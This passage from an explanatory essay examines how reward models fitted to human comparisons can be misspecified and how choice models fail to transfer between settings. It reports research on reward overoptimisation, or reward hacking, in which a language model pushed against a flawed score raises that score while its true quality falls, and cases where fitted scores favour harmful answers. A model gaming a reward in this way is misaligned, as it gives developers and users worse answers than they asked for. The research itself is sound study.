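Each answer usually appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 chatbots, enough to estimate a score for each. One comparison is too few to estimate an answer's score separately, so the reward model has to predict scores from the text, much as a travel model predicts utility from times and fares.

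Almost everything about the setting then changes. The prompts are new, and the answers may come from a different language model. The users may not want the same things as the raters. The menu grows from two answers to everything the language model could write, and training keeps changing which answers it writes.

### Scores on different prompts

Suppose a network scores two answers to a recipe request at 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question at 12 and 11. It predicts that 73% of raters will pick the first answer in each case, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to each score doesn't change any predicted choice. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether the tax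 answers are better than the recipes.

This does no harm when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt, but it matters if she keeps only the answers that score above 10 or looks for the prompts her system handles worst. The network does give a definite gap between the scores of the recipes and the tax answers, but that gap comes from how the network generalises, not from the raters' choices.

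Comparisons between answers to different prompts would supply the missing links. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. They prove that, under certain assumptions, raters choose more accurately when the prompts differ, because the answers then differ more in quality on average. But they assume that raters judge these pairs by the same standard as any others, and it is not obvious how a rater should choose between a good recipe and a good explanation of tax law.

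### Near-duplicate answers

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, adapt Debreu's bus example, using three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline", which duplicates "cat". Fitting a logit model to menus that contain such duplicates can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and raters always see two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. Raters who want the popular kind divide evenly between its two answers, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the third answer gets 40%. The fitted score of the unpopular kind is then higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29, and training pushes the language model towards what most people don't want. If raters see one answer of each kind, the popular kind scores higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41.

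Xu and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, and picked an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to 800 pairs agreed with the simulated raters on about 70% of new pairs. A second model, fitted to 800 menus with one short answer and three informative ones, agreed with them on fewer than half. Xu and colleagues reported only one prompt and used no human raters, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on either. If three informative answers split 70% of the choices evenly, each gets about 23%, which is less than the short answer's 30%.

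Xu and colleagues suggest splitting each choice from a longer menu into pairs, with the chosen answer beating each of the others. That wouldn't help here, because the short answer would win 0.9 of every 1.6 pairs that match it with an informative answer. It wins three such pairs in the 30% of cases where it is chosen and loses one in each of the other 70%. Asking raters to rank all four answers would fix the problem, because people who want information would put all three informative answers above the short one.

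Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual procedure, which asks raters to choose between two answers. Other algorithms can have the flaw even when raters compare only two answers. One of them sets each answer's weight to the probability that a language model writes it. If there are 10 ways to write the popular kind of answer and 100 ways to write the other, fitting a 60% preference for the popular kind makes the language model write that kind only 13% of the time. Long answers can be phrased in more ways than short ones, so they expect this method to favour length.

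### Raters with different aims

Sun and colleagues interpret the independent Gumbel terms behind the Bradley–Terry model as raters' personal biases towards particular answers. But a rater who likes short answers will tend to like all of them, so her biases towards them are not independent.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the fitted score ranks answers by their average probability of beating another answer. This is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks below them.

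Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The fitted score therefore ranks them B, A, C, an order that no rater holds. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have ranked first. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the language model wrote when the developers collected their data.

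Comparisons also don't record how much people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility from this information and 20% gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but a reward model fitted to the customers' comparisons scores including it 1.39 lower than leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

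They also measured the effect of mixing two rating criteria in a public data set from Anthropic. Raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the usual fit ignores which criterion they used. The second column below shows how often the fitted score was higher for a harmful answer than for a safe one, on prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into misbehaving. The third shows how often the score matched raters' judgments of which answer was more helpful.

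| Comparisons used for fitting | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled score is a compromise between the judgments of two groups of raters, neither of which was asked to make that compromise. It is still higher for the harmful answer a quarter of the time, because a harmful answer that does what the user asked looks helpful.

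### Outcomes and decisions

Researchers also train agents, such as simulated robots, on people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. The usual model of these comparisons assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they instead compare regret, meaning how much worse the decisions in each clip were than the best available.

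Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual rule predicts that people's preferences will split evenly. But the first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With a scale of 1, the regret rule predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

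*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports that regret describes people's preferences better than the usual rule does. If so, a researcher who fits the usual rule gets a "reward" for each step that is actually the step's advantage, which measures how it compares with the best step available there. An advantage already includes the consequences of acting in the source environment. If the goal moves, the fitted values will still be higher for steps towards the old one, just as a model in which drivers like turning left still predicts that they will head towards a bridge after it closes.

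The problem is smaller for chatbots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that researchers can derive the main method for tuning language models from either the reward rule or the regret rule. When raters judge a complete answer and nothing follows it, regret is the best achievable reward for the prompt minus the reward of that answer. The best achievable reward is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two of them, and the two rules predict the same choices. The rules can differ again when raters judge one turn of a longer conversation, such as a question that leads the user to give a better answer later.

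### When only the ranking matters

Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry model by arguing that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, not predict how often people prefer one to another. If the true probabilities follow Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes, the fitted scores may be stretched or squeezed, but the best of 16 answers stays the same. A simple classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison can serve the same purpose, so they consider the Bradley–Terry form adequate but not necessary.

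This is a good defence for best-of-n sampling. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, because developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, and the size of the scores then determines how far training moves the model. A better formula also doesn't help when no single ranking exists, as with A, B and C. The defence also requires the ranking to be right for the answers that optimisation selects, which are often rare in the fitting data.

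### Optimising against a fitted score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The language model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time.

| Answer | How often it appears | True quality | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

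Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of unseen pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, with ties counting half. If raters always preferred the better answer, this score would be 92% accurate on random pairs of different answers. The next table shows the results of using this score for best-of-n sampling.

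| Answers drawn per prompt | Average fitted score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.403 |

At first, selection mostly replaces the second answer with the first, so quality improves. With more draws, the third answer is more likely to appear, and it is selected whenever it does. The fitted score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show when quality falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares the textbook's title, describes this as making decisions with a misspecified model, and lists repetitive and overly long answers among the typical results.

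An imperfect score doesn't always have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer is harmless. Errors matter if they favour the answers that optimisation selects. Depending on the errors, true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Because human labels are expensive, they let a large reward model stand in for the raters and treated its scores as the truth. They fitted smaller reward models to its choices and optimised against them. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n sampling it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,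 or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as its square root, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

which peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, ln *d* replaces *d* inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but a penalty on divergence only had the effect of stopping training sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

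Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of ln *M* or of the divergence, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons limits the gain because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers. If quality is normally distributed, the best of that many answers is only about √(2 ln 2*M*) standard deviations above average, and the data contain no information about any others. Optimising beyond that point can't bring further gains and may do damage.

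They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in for raters, fitting smaller models to between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. On 128 new prompts, the highest true score followed the formula closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to *M* fitted far worse, at 0.571. If the gain is proportional to √(ln *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. The prompts were new, but the same language model wrote the answers for fitting and testing, which makes this an easier transfer than most developers face. Neither study accounts for errors in the stand-in itself, which real raters would expose.

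### New prompts, new tasks and newer models

Many developers compare reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts with one better and one worse answer each. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people instead of prompts from existing tests, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Most of that drop could come from the longer menu of answers rather than from a failure to transfer to new prompts. Most cases in the new test have one good answer and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), and a model that beats each bad answer 90% of the time, independently, will get all three comparisons right only 73% of the time.

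More usefully, scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with how well reward models work in practice. Scores on the old benchmark, RewardBench, no longer did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when the reward models were used in training.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested language models trained to evaluate answers, rather than Bradley–Terry reward models, on answers from newer language models. Every judge did worse on the newer answers, whatever its base model and training method. The drop was larger for olympiad mathematics than for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Retraining on the newer answers improved every judge, so at least part of the drop came from outdated training data rather than from the newer answers being harder to judge.

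For new tasks, the clearest recent measurements concern a different kind of score, produced by checking answers against written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions and tested it on a different set, HealthBench-Hard. The true score there peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Over-optimisation therefore also affects scores that aren't fitted to human comparisons, and a developer who watches only the training score can miss it on new tasks.

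### Remedies and their effects

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the new outputs and fit the score again. In the study of judges, retraining on newer answers raised performance on MMLU-Pro by 3.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.4 points for a 24-billion-parameter one, with larger gains in mathematics. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each further round of human feedback brings a smaller improvement. Developers also have to know when a new round is due, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for answers that score unusually high but do badly on independent checks.

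An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in some respect, such as their random starting values. The developer uses the lowest of their scores, or subtracts a penalty when the scores differ. Suppose a second model gives the two common answers in the example above the same scores as the first, but gives the rare one only 0.40. Taking the lower score for each answer ranks the best answer first again. If both models have learned the same mistake, perhaps because raters favoured long answers, their scores will agree and the ensemble won't help. This fits the conclusion of Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it.

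To account for differences between raters, Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that people disagree or judge by different criteria. They then ranked answers pessimistically, by the 1st percentile of each distribution. On the pooled data, this reduced the share of cases in which the harmful answer scored higher from 25.1% to 13.4%, while agreement on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The network was trained without labels showing which comparisons were about harm. Ranking by the average of the same distributions raised the harmful share to 32.1%, so the improvement depended on the pessimistic ranking. But that ranking penalises every answer that divides people, including one that tells students about Pell Grants.

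Another option is to replace the single score with a network that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people will prefer. Munos and colleagues (2023), cited by Sun and colleagues, point out that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A network that compares both answers can, but no answer in a cycle is best, so the developer needs a different goal, such as a mixture of answers that no rival beats more than half the time. The choice of goal matters even without a cycle. In the earlier example with 60% and 40% of raters, this approach picks A, which beats either rival 60% of the time, while the pooled score picks B. The ranking of A and B no longer depends on whether C was in the data, but 40% of people get the answer they like least.

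## Judging a transfer before relying on it

A reward model that ranks held-out pairs of answers accurately may still fail on answers from a newer language model, because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the pairs used for fitting. Any choice model has this problem if a researcher tests it only on a random part of her own data.

### Holding out a setting instead of a sample

Suppose an experimenter asks 1,000 people in one country to value 25 gambles by naming the sure amount they would accept in place of each. She sets aside a random fifth of the answers for testing. The crudest model she could fit to the rest is a lookup table, which predicts each gamble's average answer. Liang points out that with enough answers per gamble, such a table comes close to the lowest error that any model using the same information can achieve. It will therefore predict the test answers very well,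 but it can't make a prediction for a 26th gamble.

The held-out data should differ from the rest in the same way that the target will differ from the source. A random sample won't do this, because it differs from the rest only by chance. If a researcher holds out five whole gambles, a lookup table fails because it has no values for them, while a formula that links prizes and probabilities to values makes predictions she can test. Holding out a whole country tests whether people there value the same gambles in the same way as people elsewhere.

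Parady's (2020) lecture slides, *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling*, call the random kind of test internal validation. External validation uses data from another place, another period or another kind of survey. The slides also summarise a review of 226 transport articles, of which 92% reported how well the model fitted and 65% drew a policy-relevant inference, such as the effect of a price change, but only 18% reported a validation measure.

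### A forecast interval for the next setting

A forecaster with data from many settings can estimate how large the transfer error is likely to be in the next one. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, set out a method that uses this error and two ratios based on it:

- Normalised transfer error is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the candidate models achieves when fitted to the target data.
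- Transfer deterioration is the transfer error divided by the error of the same model when fitted to the target data.

Suppose a model fitted in one country and used in another misses people's valuations by $6 on a typical gamble, which is its transfer error. Refitted in the second country, it misses by $5, and the best candidate fitted there misses by $4. The normalised error is then 6/4 = 1.5, and the deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. A forecaster choosing between models needs the transfer error or its normalised version. The deterioration, which is related to the transfer index, helps her decide whether to pay for target data and refit. A low deterioration doesn't mean the forecast can be trusted, because a model that is equally bad everywhere also has one.

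Andrews and colleagues had valuations of two-outcome gambles from 44 groups of participants, or subject pools. They fitted each model to one pool, scored it on another, and repeated this for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. Their forecast interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors. The probability that it contains the error in a new pool is at least

2τ × (n − r) / (n + 1) − 1

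where n is the number of observed pools, r is the number used for each fit, and τ is the upper percentile written as a fraction. Here the formula gives 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 = 0.816, which they report as 81%.

The guarantee is below 90% because nobody has observed the new pool yet. With it there are 45 pools and 1,980 ordered pairs, and the researcher has seen 43/45 of those pairs, or 95.6%. In the worst case, every unseen pair has an error above her upper limit. The limit then exceeds the errors of 95% of the 95.6%, which is 90.8% of all pairs, so the new error has a chance of up to 9.2% of being above the interval. By the same argument, it has a chance of up to 9.2% of being below, so the interval contains it with a probability of at least 81.6%. If no two errors are equal, that probability is also at most about 91%.

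A forecaster with data from few settings can guarantee much less. With five towns, even the largest observed error is guaranteed only a probability of at least 4/6, or 67%, of exceeding the next town's error. She needs 19 towns for the largest observed error to be a 90% upper limit. Surveying more people in each of the five towns would make the fitted models more precise but would not raise the 67% guarantee.

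### When the next setting is not a typical one

The calculation assumes that settings are exchangeable, meaning that the new pool comes from the same population of pools as the old ones, and any of the 45 could equally well have been the new one. Selection can break this assumption. Andrews and colleagues cite Hunt Allcott's 2015 finding that the sites that took part in energy-saving experiments differed from others in ways that affected the results.

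They therefore also derive a weaker guarantee. It assumes that each kind of setting is between 1/Γ and Γ times as common among possible targets as among the sources. The forecaster gives more weight to pairs whose second pool resembles a likely target, and takes percentiles of the weighted errors. The n + 1 in the formula becomes n + Γ². With 44 pools, the guarantee falls from 81% to 70% when Γ is 2, to 54% when it is 3, and to 18% when it is 5. If the forecaster doesn't know the weights, she can use the highest upper limit that any weights within these bounds would produce.

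The interval's meaning also depends on how a setting is defined. Thirty of the 44 pools came from a single study of 30 countries, and the other 14 came from 13 papers, so the interval applies to a new pool from a similar mixture, not to a pool from a new paper. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one setting and reached similar conclusions about the models, but with 14 settings, the interval between the same percentiles has a guaranteed coverage of only 65%.

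A policy change such as the opening of BART breaks exchangeability, because the data from before and after the opening are different in kind. The method still works if the forecaster has data on many earlier openings, each with a model fitted beforehand and an outcome recorded afterwards, and if the new railway resembles the earlier ones. Each before-and-after pair then counts as one setting.

### Where flexible learners lost their advantage

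Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods. Expected utility has one parameter, for risk aversion. Cumulative prospect theory has four, which account for people treating losses differently from gains and misjudging probabilities. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, while kernel regression bases its predictions on similar gambles in the data.

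Within pools, both flexible learners beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, but not by much. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times. Liang reports several studies in which economic models came close to the best achievable accuracy on tasks of this kind, so the flexible learners had little room to improve on them.

The models ranked differently when they were transferred between pools. The 81% interval for normalised transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest. Both models did almost as well as a locally fitted one on favourable pairs of pools, but the forest did much worse than prospect theory on unfavourable pairs. When Andrews and colleagues tuned the flexible learners by cross-validation within the source pool, the learners scored better in that pool but transferred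 worse than with default settings.

The forest did badly mainly when the gambles changed. In the 30-country study, 29 pools valued the same 27 gambles and the remaining one valued 23 of them. Among these pools, the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across models. Some differences remained in the two ratios, though they were smaller than before. The people still differed from country to country, so if the forest's flexibility had made it fit quirks of one group that don't recur in the next, it should have done badly here as well.

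Their small example shows how this happens. People in the source value an even chance of winning $10 at $3. Expected utility with the right degree of risk aversion fits this value perfectly, and so does a decision tree that predicts $3 for every gamble. In a second pool, people value the same gamble at $4, and both models are wrong by $1. In a third, people face a new gamble that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise, and they value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, but the tree still predicts $3.

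Andrews and colleagues then tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's from features of the gambles, without using anyone's valuations. Features of the source gambles cut the squared error of this prediction from 2.57 to about 1.0, and features of both sets cut it to 0.76. Features of the target gambles alone hardly helped. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the source gambles. It did not vary in three pools, and forests fitted to those pools had about 5.5 times the error of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for forests fitted to the other pools.

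This is stronger evidence against fitting flexible learners to narrow data than against the learners themselves. The gap shrank when Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to three pools instead of one.

### Larger data sets and a different crowd

More data might solve the problem of narrow data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argued that machine learning had struggled to predict human decisions mainly because the data sets were too small. They collected more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 decision problems. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used this data set, choices13k, to train a series of neural networks with fewer and fewer built-in assumptions. The least constrained network fitted best. The review *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes the theory they drew from it, in which people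 mix several strategies depending on features of the gamble, such as its largest and smallest outcomes.

Bourgin and colleagues also proposed a way to use theory when data on human choices are scarce. They first trained a network on choices generated by a psychological model, BEAST ("Best Estimate and Sampling Tools"), then continued training it on choices people had made. BEAST assumes that people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the chance of regretting a choice.

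In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether such networks carry over between two data sets. CPC15 has 150 problems and 446 participants in Israeli laboratories, while choices13k has participants who worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The table converts their results on held-out problems into the typical error, in percentage points, in the predicted share of participants choosing a gamble.

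| Model | Fitted to | Error, laboratory | Error, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Network, pretrained on BEAST | Laboratory | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Network, no pretraining | Online | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Network, pretrained on BEAST | Online | 11.7 | 10.0 |

Training on the laboratory choices improved the network's predictions for further laboratory problems, but it predicted the online choices slightly less well than BEAST alone. The networks fitted to the much larger online set did worse than BEAST in the laboratory, so the set's size had not made it representative of choices made elsewhere. Pretraining reduced the online network's errors on both sets, but its improvement on the laboratory set isn't purely transfer, because the pretraining choices imitated those in CPC15.

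Thomas and colleagues traced much of the gap to decision noise. The two networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better than the other, and the online network always predicted choices closer to an even split. When one gamble was at least as good at every level of payoff, the share choosing it was mostly between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

Thomas and colleagues then adjusted the laboratory network for noisier participants. In the adjusted model, 27.6% of people guess, and everyone else's log odds are multiplied by 0.62, which is the same as lowering the scale of a logit model. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, shrinking the log odds lowers the prediction to 86%, and adding the guessing lowers it further to 76%. The adjustment cut the online error from 16.6 to 12.4 points. The adjustment has only two parameters, but they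 were estimated from the online choices, so a forecaster would need some target data to do the same. Noise explains only part of the gap, since a network trained on the online choices still did better.

A network that predicts held-out problems from choices13k has partly learned how inattentive the dataset's participants were. If a firm used it to predict the choices of careful investors, the forecasts would be too close to 50/50.

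### Theory inside a flexible model

A model can combine theory with flexibility. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition to predict choices in 60 new gambling problems from data on 210 others. The winner among the 20 entries, built by some of the paper's authors, was a machine-learning model that took BEAST's predictions and the psychological mechanisms behind them as inputs. The only entry without any behavioural theory came 16th.

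Plonsky and colleagues scored each entry by the number of people whose choices a researcher would have to observe before the average of those choices predicted the next person's better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7 and the theory-free entry scored 15.2. A purely behavioural model based on BEAST scored 22.7, which was not significantly less than the winner. Theory therefore accounts for most of the winner's lead over the theory-free entry, and adding machine learning to it helped only a little.

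The theory also has to predict well. On a subset of simpler problems, without feedback or unknown probabilities, BEAST scored 15.2 and a version of prospect theory scored 7.2. Giving their predictions to a random forest raised the scores only to 16.8 and 7.6. So although prospect theory transferred well between subject pools, it isn't necessarily the best structure for other gambles. The competition drew all its problems from one defined range, so it tested predictions only for new problems within that range.

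The later version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), reports that the winning hybrid predicted two large data sets better than neural networks trained on extensive data. The hybrid also generalised to experimental contexts absent from its training, and did better there than direct extrapolation from observed choices.

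Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, combines the two approaches in the opposite order, placing a logit model on top of a flexible one. The flexible model is TabFM, a tabular foundation model from Google. Such a model learns in advance from many tables, then fills in missing entries in a new table by using other rows as examples, without changing its parameters. The data were 1,000 American adults' answers to 26 price lists. In a price list, a person chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which improves from row to row, and the answer is the row where the person switches.

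Aguiar hid each person's answers in one domain, such as risk or waiting for money, and predicted them from that person's other answers. TabFM's error was 17% lower than the error from predicting the typical person's answer, and the gain disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible answers between people. The logit model then used one set of coefficients for every domain. The next table shows how often each forecast was within two rows of the true answer.

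| Forecast | Within two rows |
|---|---|
| Typical person's answer | 40% |
| Logit model on TabFM, hidden domain left out when fitting the coefficients | 63% |
| Logit model on TabFM, all domains used | 66% |
| TabFM alone | 71% |

The logit model predicted a domain almost as well when that domain had not been used to fit its coefficients. This looks like better transfer between kinds of task than Cross-Centaur achieved, but TabFM always had 100 other people's answers to the target list as examples, so the result doesn't show how well choices could be predicted in a task that nobody has done. All the tasks were also price lists in one survey, so someone who tends to switch near the middle of any list would look consistent across domains even if her attitudes to risk and waiting were unrelated.

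### Checks that need no choices from the target

A forecaster can check a fitted model before observing any choices in the target. For example, if she raises the price of one option and holds everything else fixed, its predicted share should normally fall. In a logit model with one cost coefficient, she can check this from the coefficient's sign. In a flexible model, the direction of the effect can differ from person to person, so she has to change the inputs and compare the predictions.

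Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran such an audit in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*. They used a Swiss survey that included a proposed high-speed service called Swissmetro, and records of real trips in London. The table compares a logit model with Mitra, a tabular foundation model. Accuracy is the share of held-out choices in which the person chose the option the model rated most likely.

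| | Logit | Mitra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Swiss survey | 63.7% | 77.7% |
| Accuracy, London | 69.8% | 74.2% |
| Higher cost lowers predicted share, Swiss survey | 100% of cases | 90.3% |
| Higher cost lowers predicted share, London | 100% of cases | 50.8% |
| Value of an hour saved, Swiss survey | 79.7 francs | 0.30 francs |
| Value of an hour saved when driving, London | £18.30 | −£5.70 |

Mitra predicted more choices correctly but would be useless for setting fares, because in almost half the London cases, raising the cost of a way of travelling didn't reduce its predicted share. Wang and colleagues suggest that wealthier travellers take more expensive trips and also have strong preferences, so the model's estimated effect of cost is mixed with differences between travellers. Mitra also gave an average probability of 0.2% to options that the Swiss travellers could not have used. Testing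 on a random split of the data could not reveal any of these problems, because wealthy travellers still take the more expensive trips in held-out data from the same source.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. As Parady notes, a model that gives the chosen option a probability of 34%, and the other two options 33% each, gets the same accuracy score as one that gives the chosen option 90%. Log-likelihood scores the second model higher.

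To remedy this, Wang and colleagues first fit a logit model with the time and cost coefficients forced to be negative, then freeze those coefficients and add a correction based on the foundation model's predictions. This raised accuracy to 76.6% on the Swiss data and about 72% in London. Higher costs also always lowered predicted demand, but the method guarantees this result because the correction stays fixed when the price changes, so the response to a new fare comes entirely from the logit coefficients.

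An estimate with the right sign can still be the wrong size. The London logit model values an hour saved on public transport at £1.76, well below Wang and colleagues' own benchmark of £5 to £20 for London commuters. Mitra's median of £7.47 falls inside that range, but 40% of its individual estimates are negative. A forecaster should therefore check the signs, the typical size and the spread. These checks don't test transfer, because a model with sensible responses can still misrepresent tastes in a new city.

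The other check compares the target's attributes with those in the source. If bus fares in the source ran from $1 to $3, a forecast for a $5 fare relies on the model's formula outside its tested range. Busemeyer and Wang's cubic formula turned downwards beyond its tested range. Combinations of attributes also matter. If every long journey in the source was expensive, a long, cheap journey in the target is new, even if its length and price each fall within the source's range. The forecaster can find the most similar source options for each target option and count the target options that have no close match.

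This check addresses the weakness that Andrews and colleagues found in flexible learners, but it can't detect a difference in the people. A town with identical buses and fares would pass even if its residents cared half as much about time.

### A checklist

The steps are ordered roughly from least to most expensive, so a forecaster can stop and repair the model before paying for new data.

| Step | Sign of failure |
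|---|---|
| 1. List what the forecast carries over (weights, coefficients, scale, constants) and match the definitions of every attribute. | The target data lack an attribute or measure it differently, or an option has a constant that nobody has estimated. |
| 2. Compare the target's menus and attributes with the source's. | Target options have values or combinations that never occur in the source. |
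| 3. Change one attribute at a time and recalculate the predictions. | Demand rises with price, the value of time is negative or implausible, or unavailable options get a positive probability. |
| 4. Hold out whole settings that differ as the target will, and compare a simple structured model. | The error is much larger than on a random hold-out, or the simple model does better. |
| 5. Build a forecast interval from all pairs of observed settings. | An error at the upper limit would reverse the decision, or there are too few settings for a useful guarantee. |
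| 6. Collect a small sample of target choices and score the unchanged model on it. | The predicted shares are wrong, or refitting the constants, the scale or the coefficients reduces the error on further target choices by more than chance would. |
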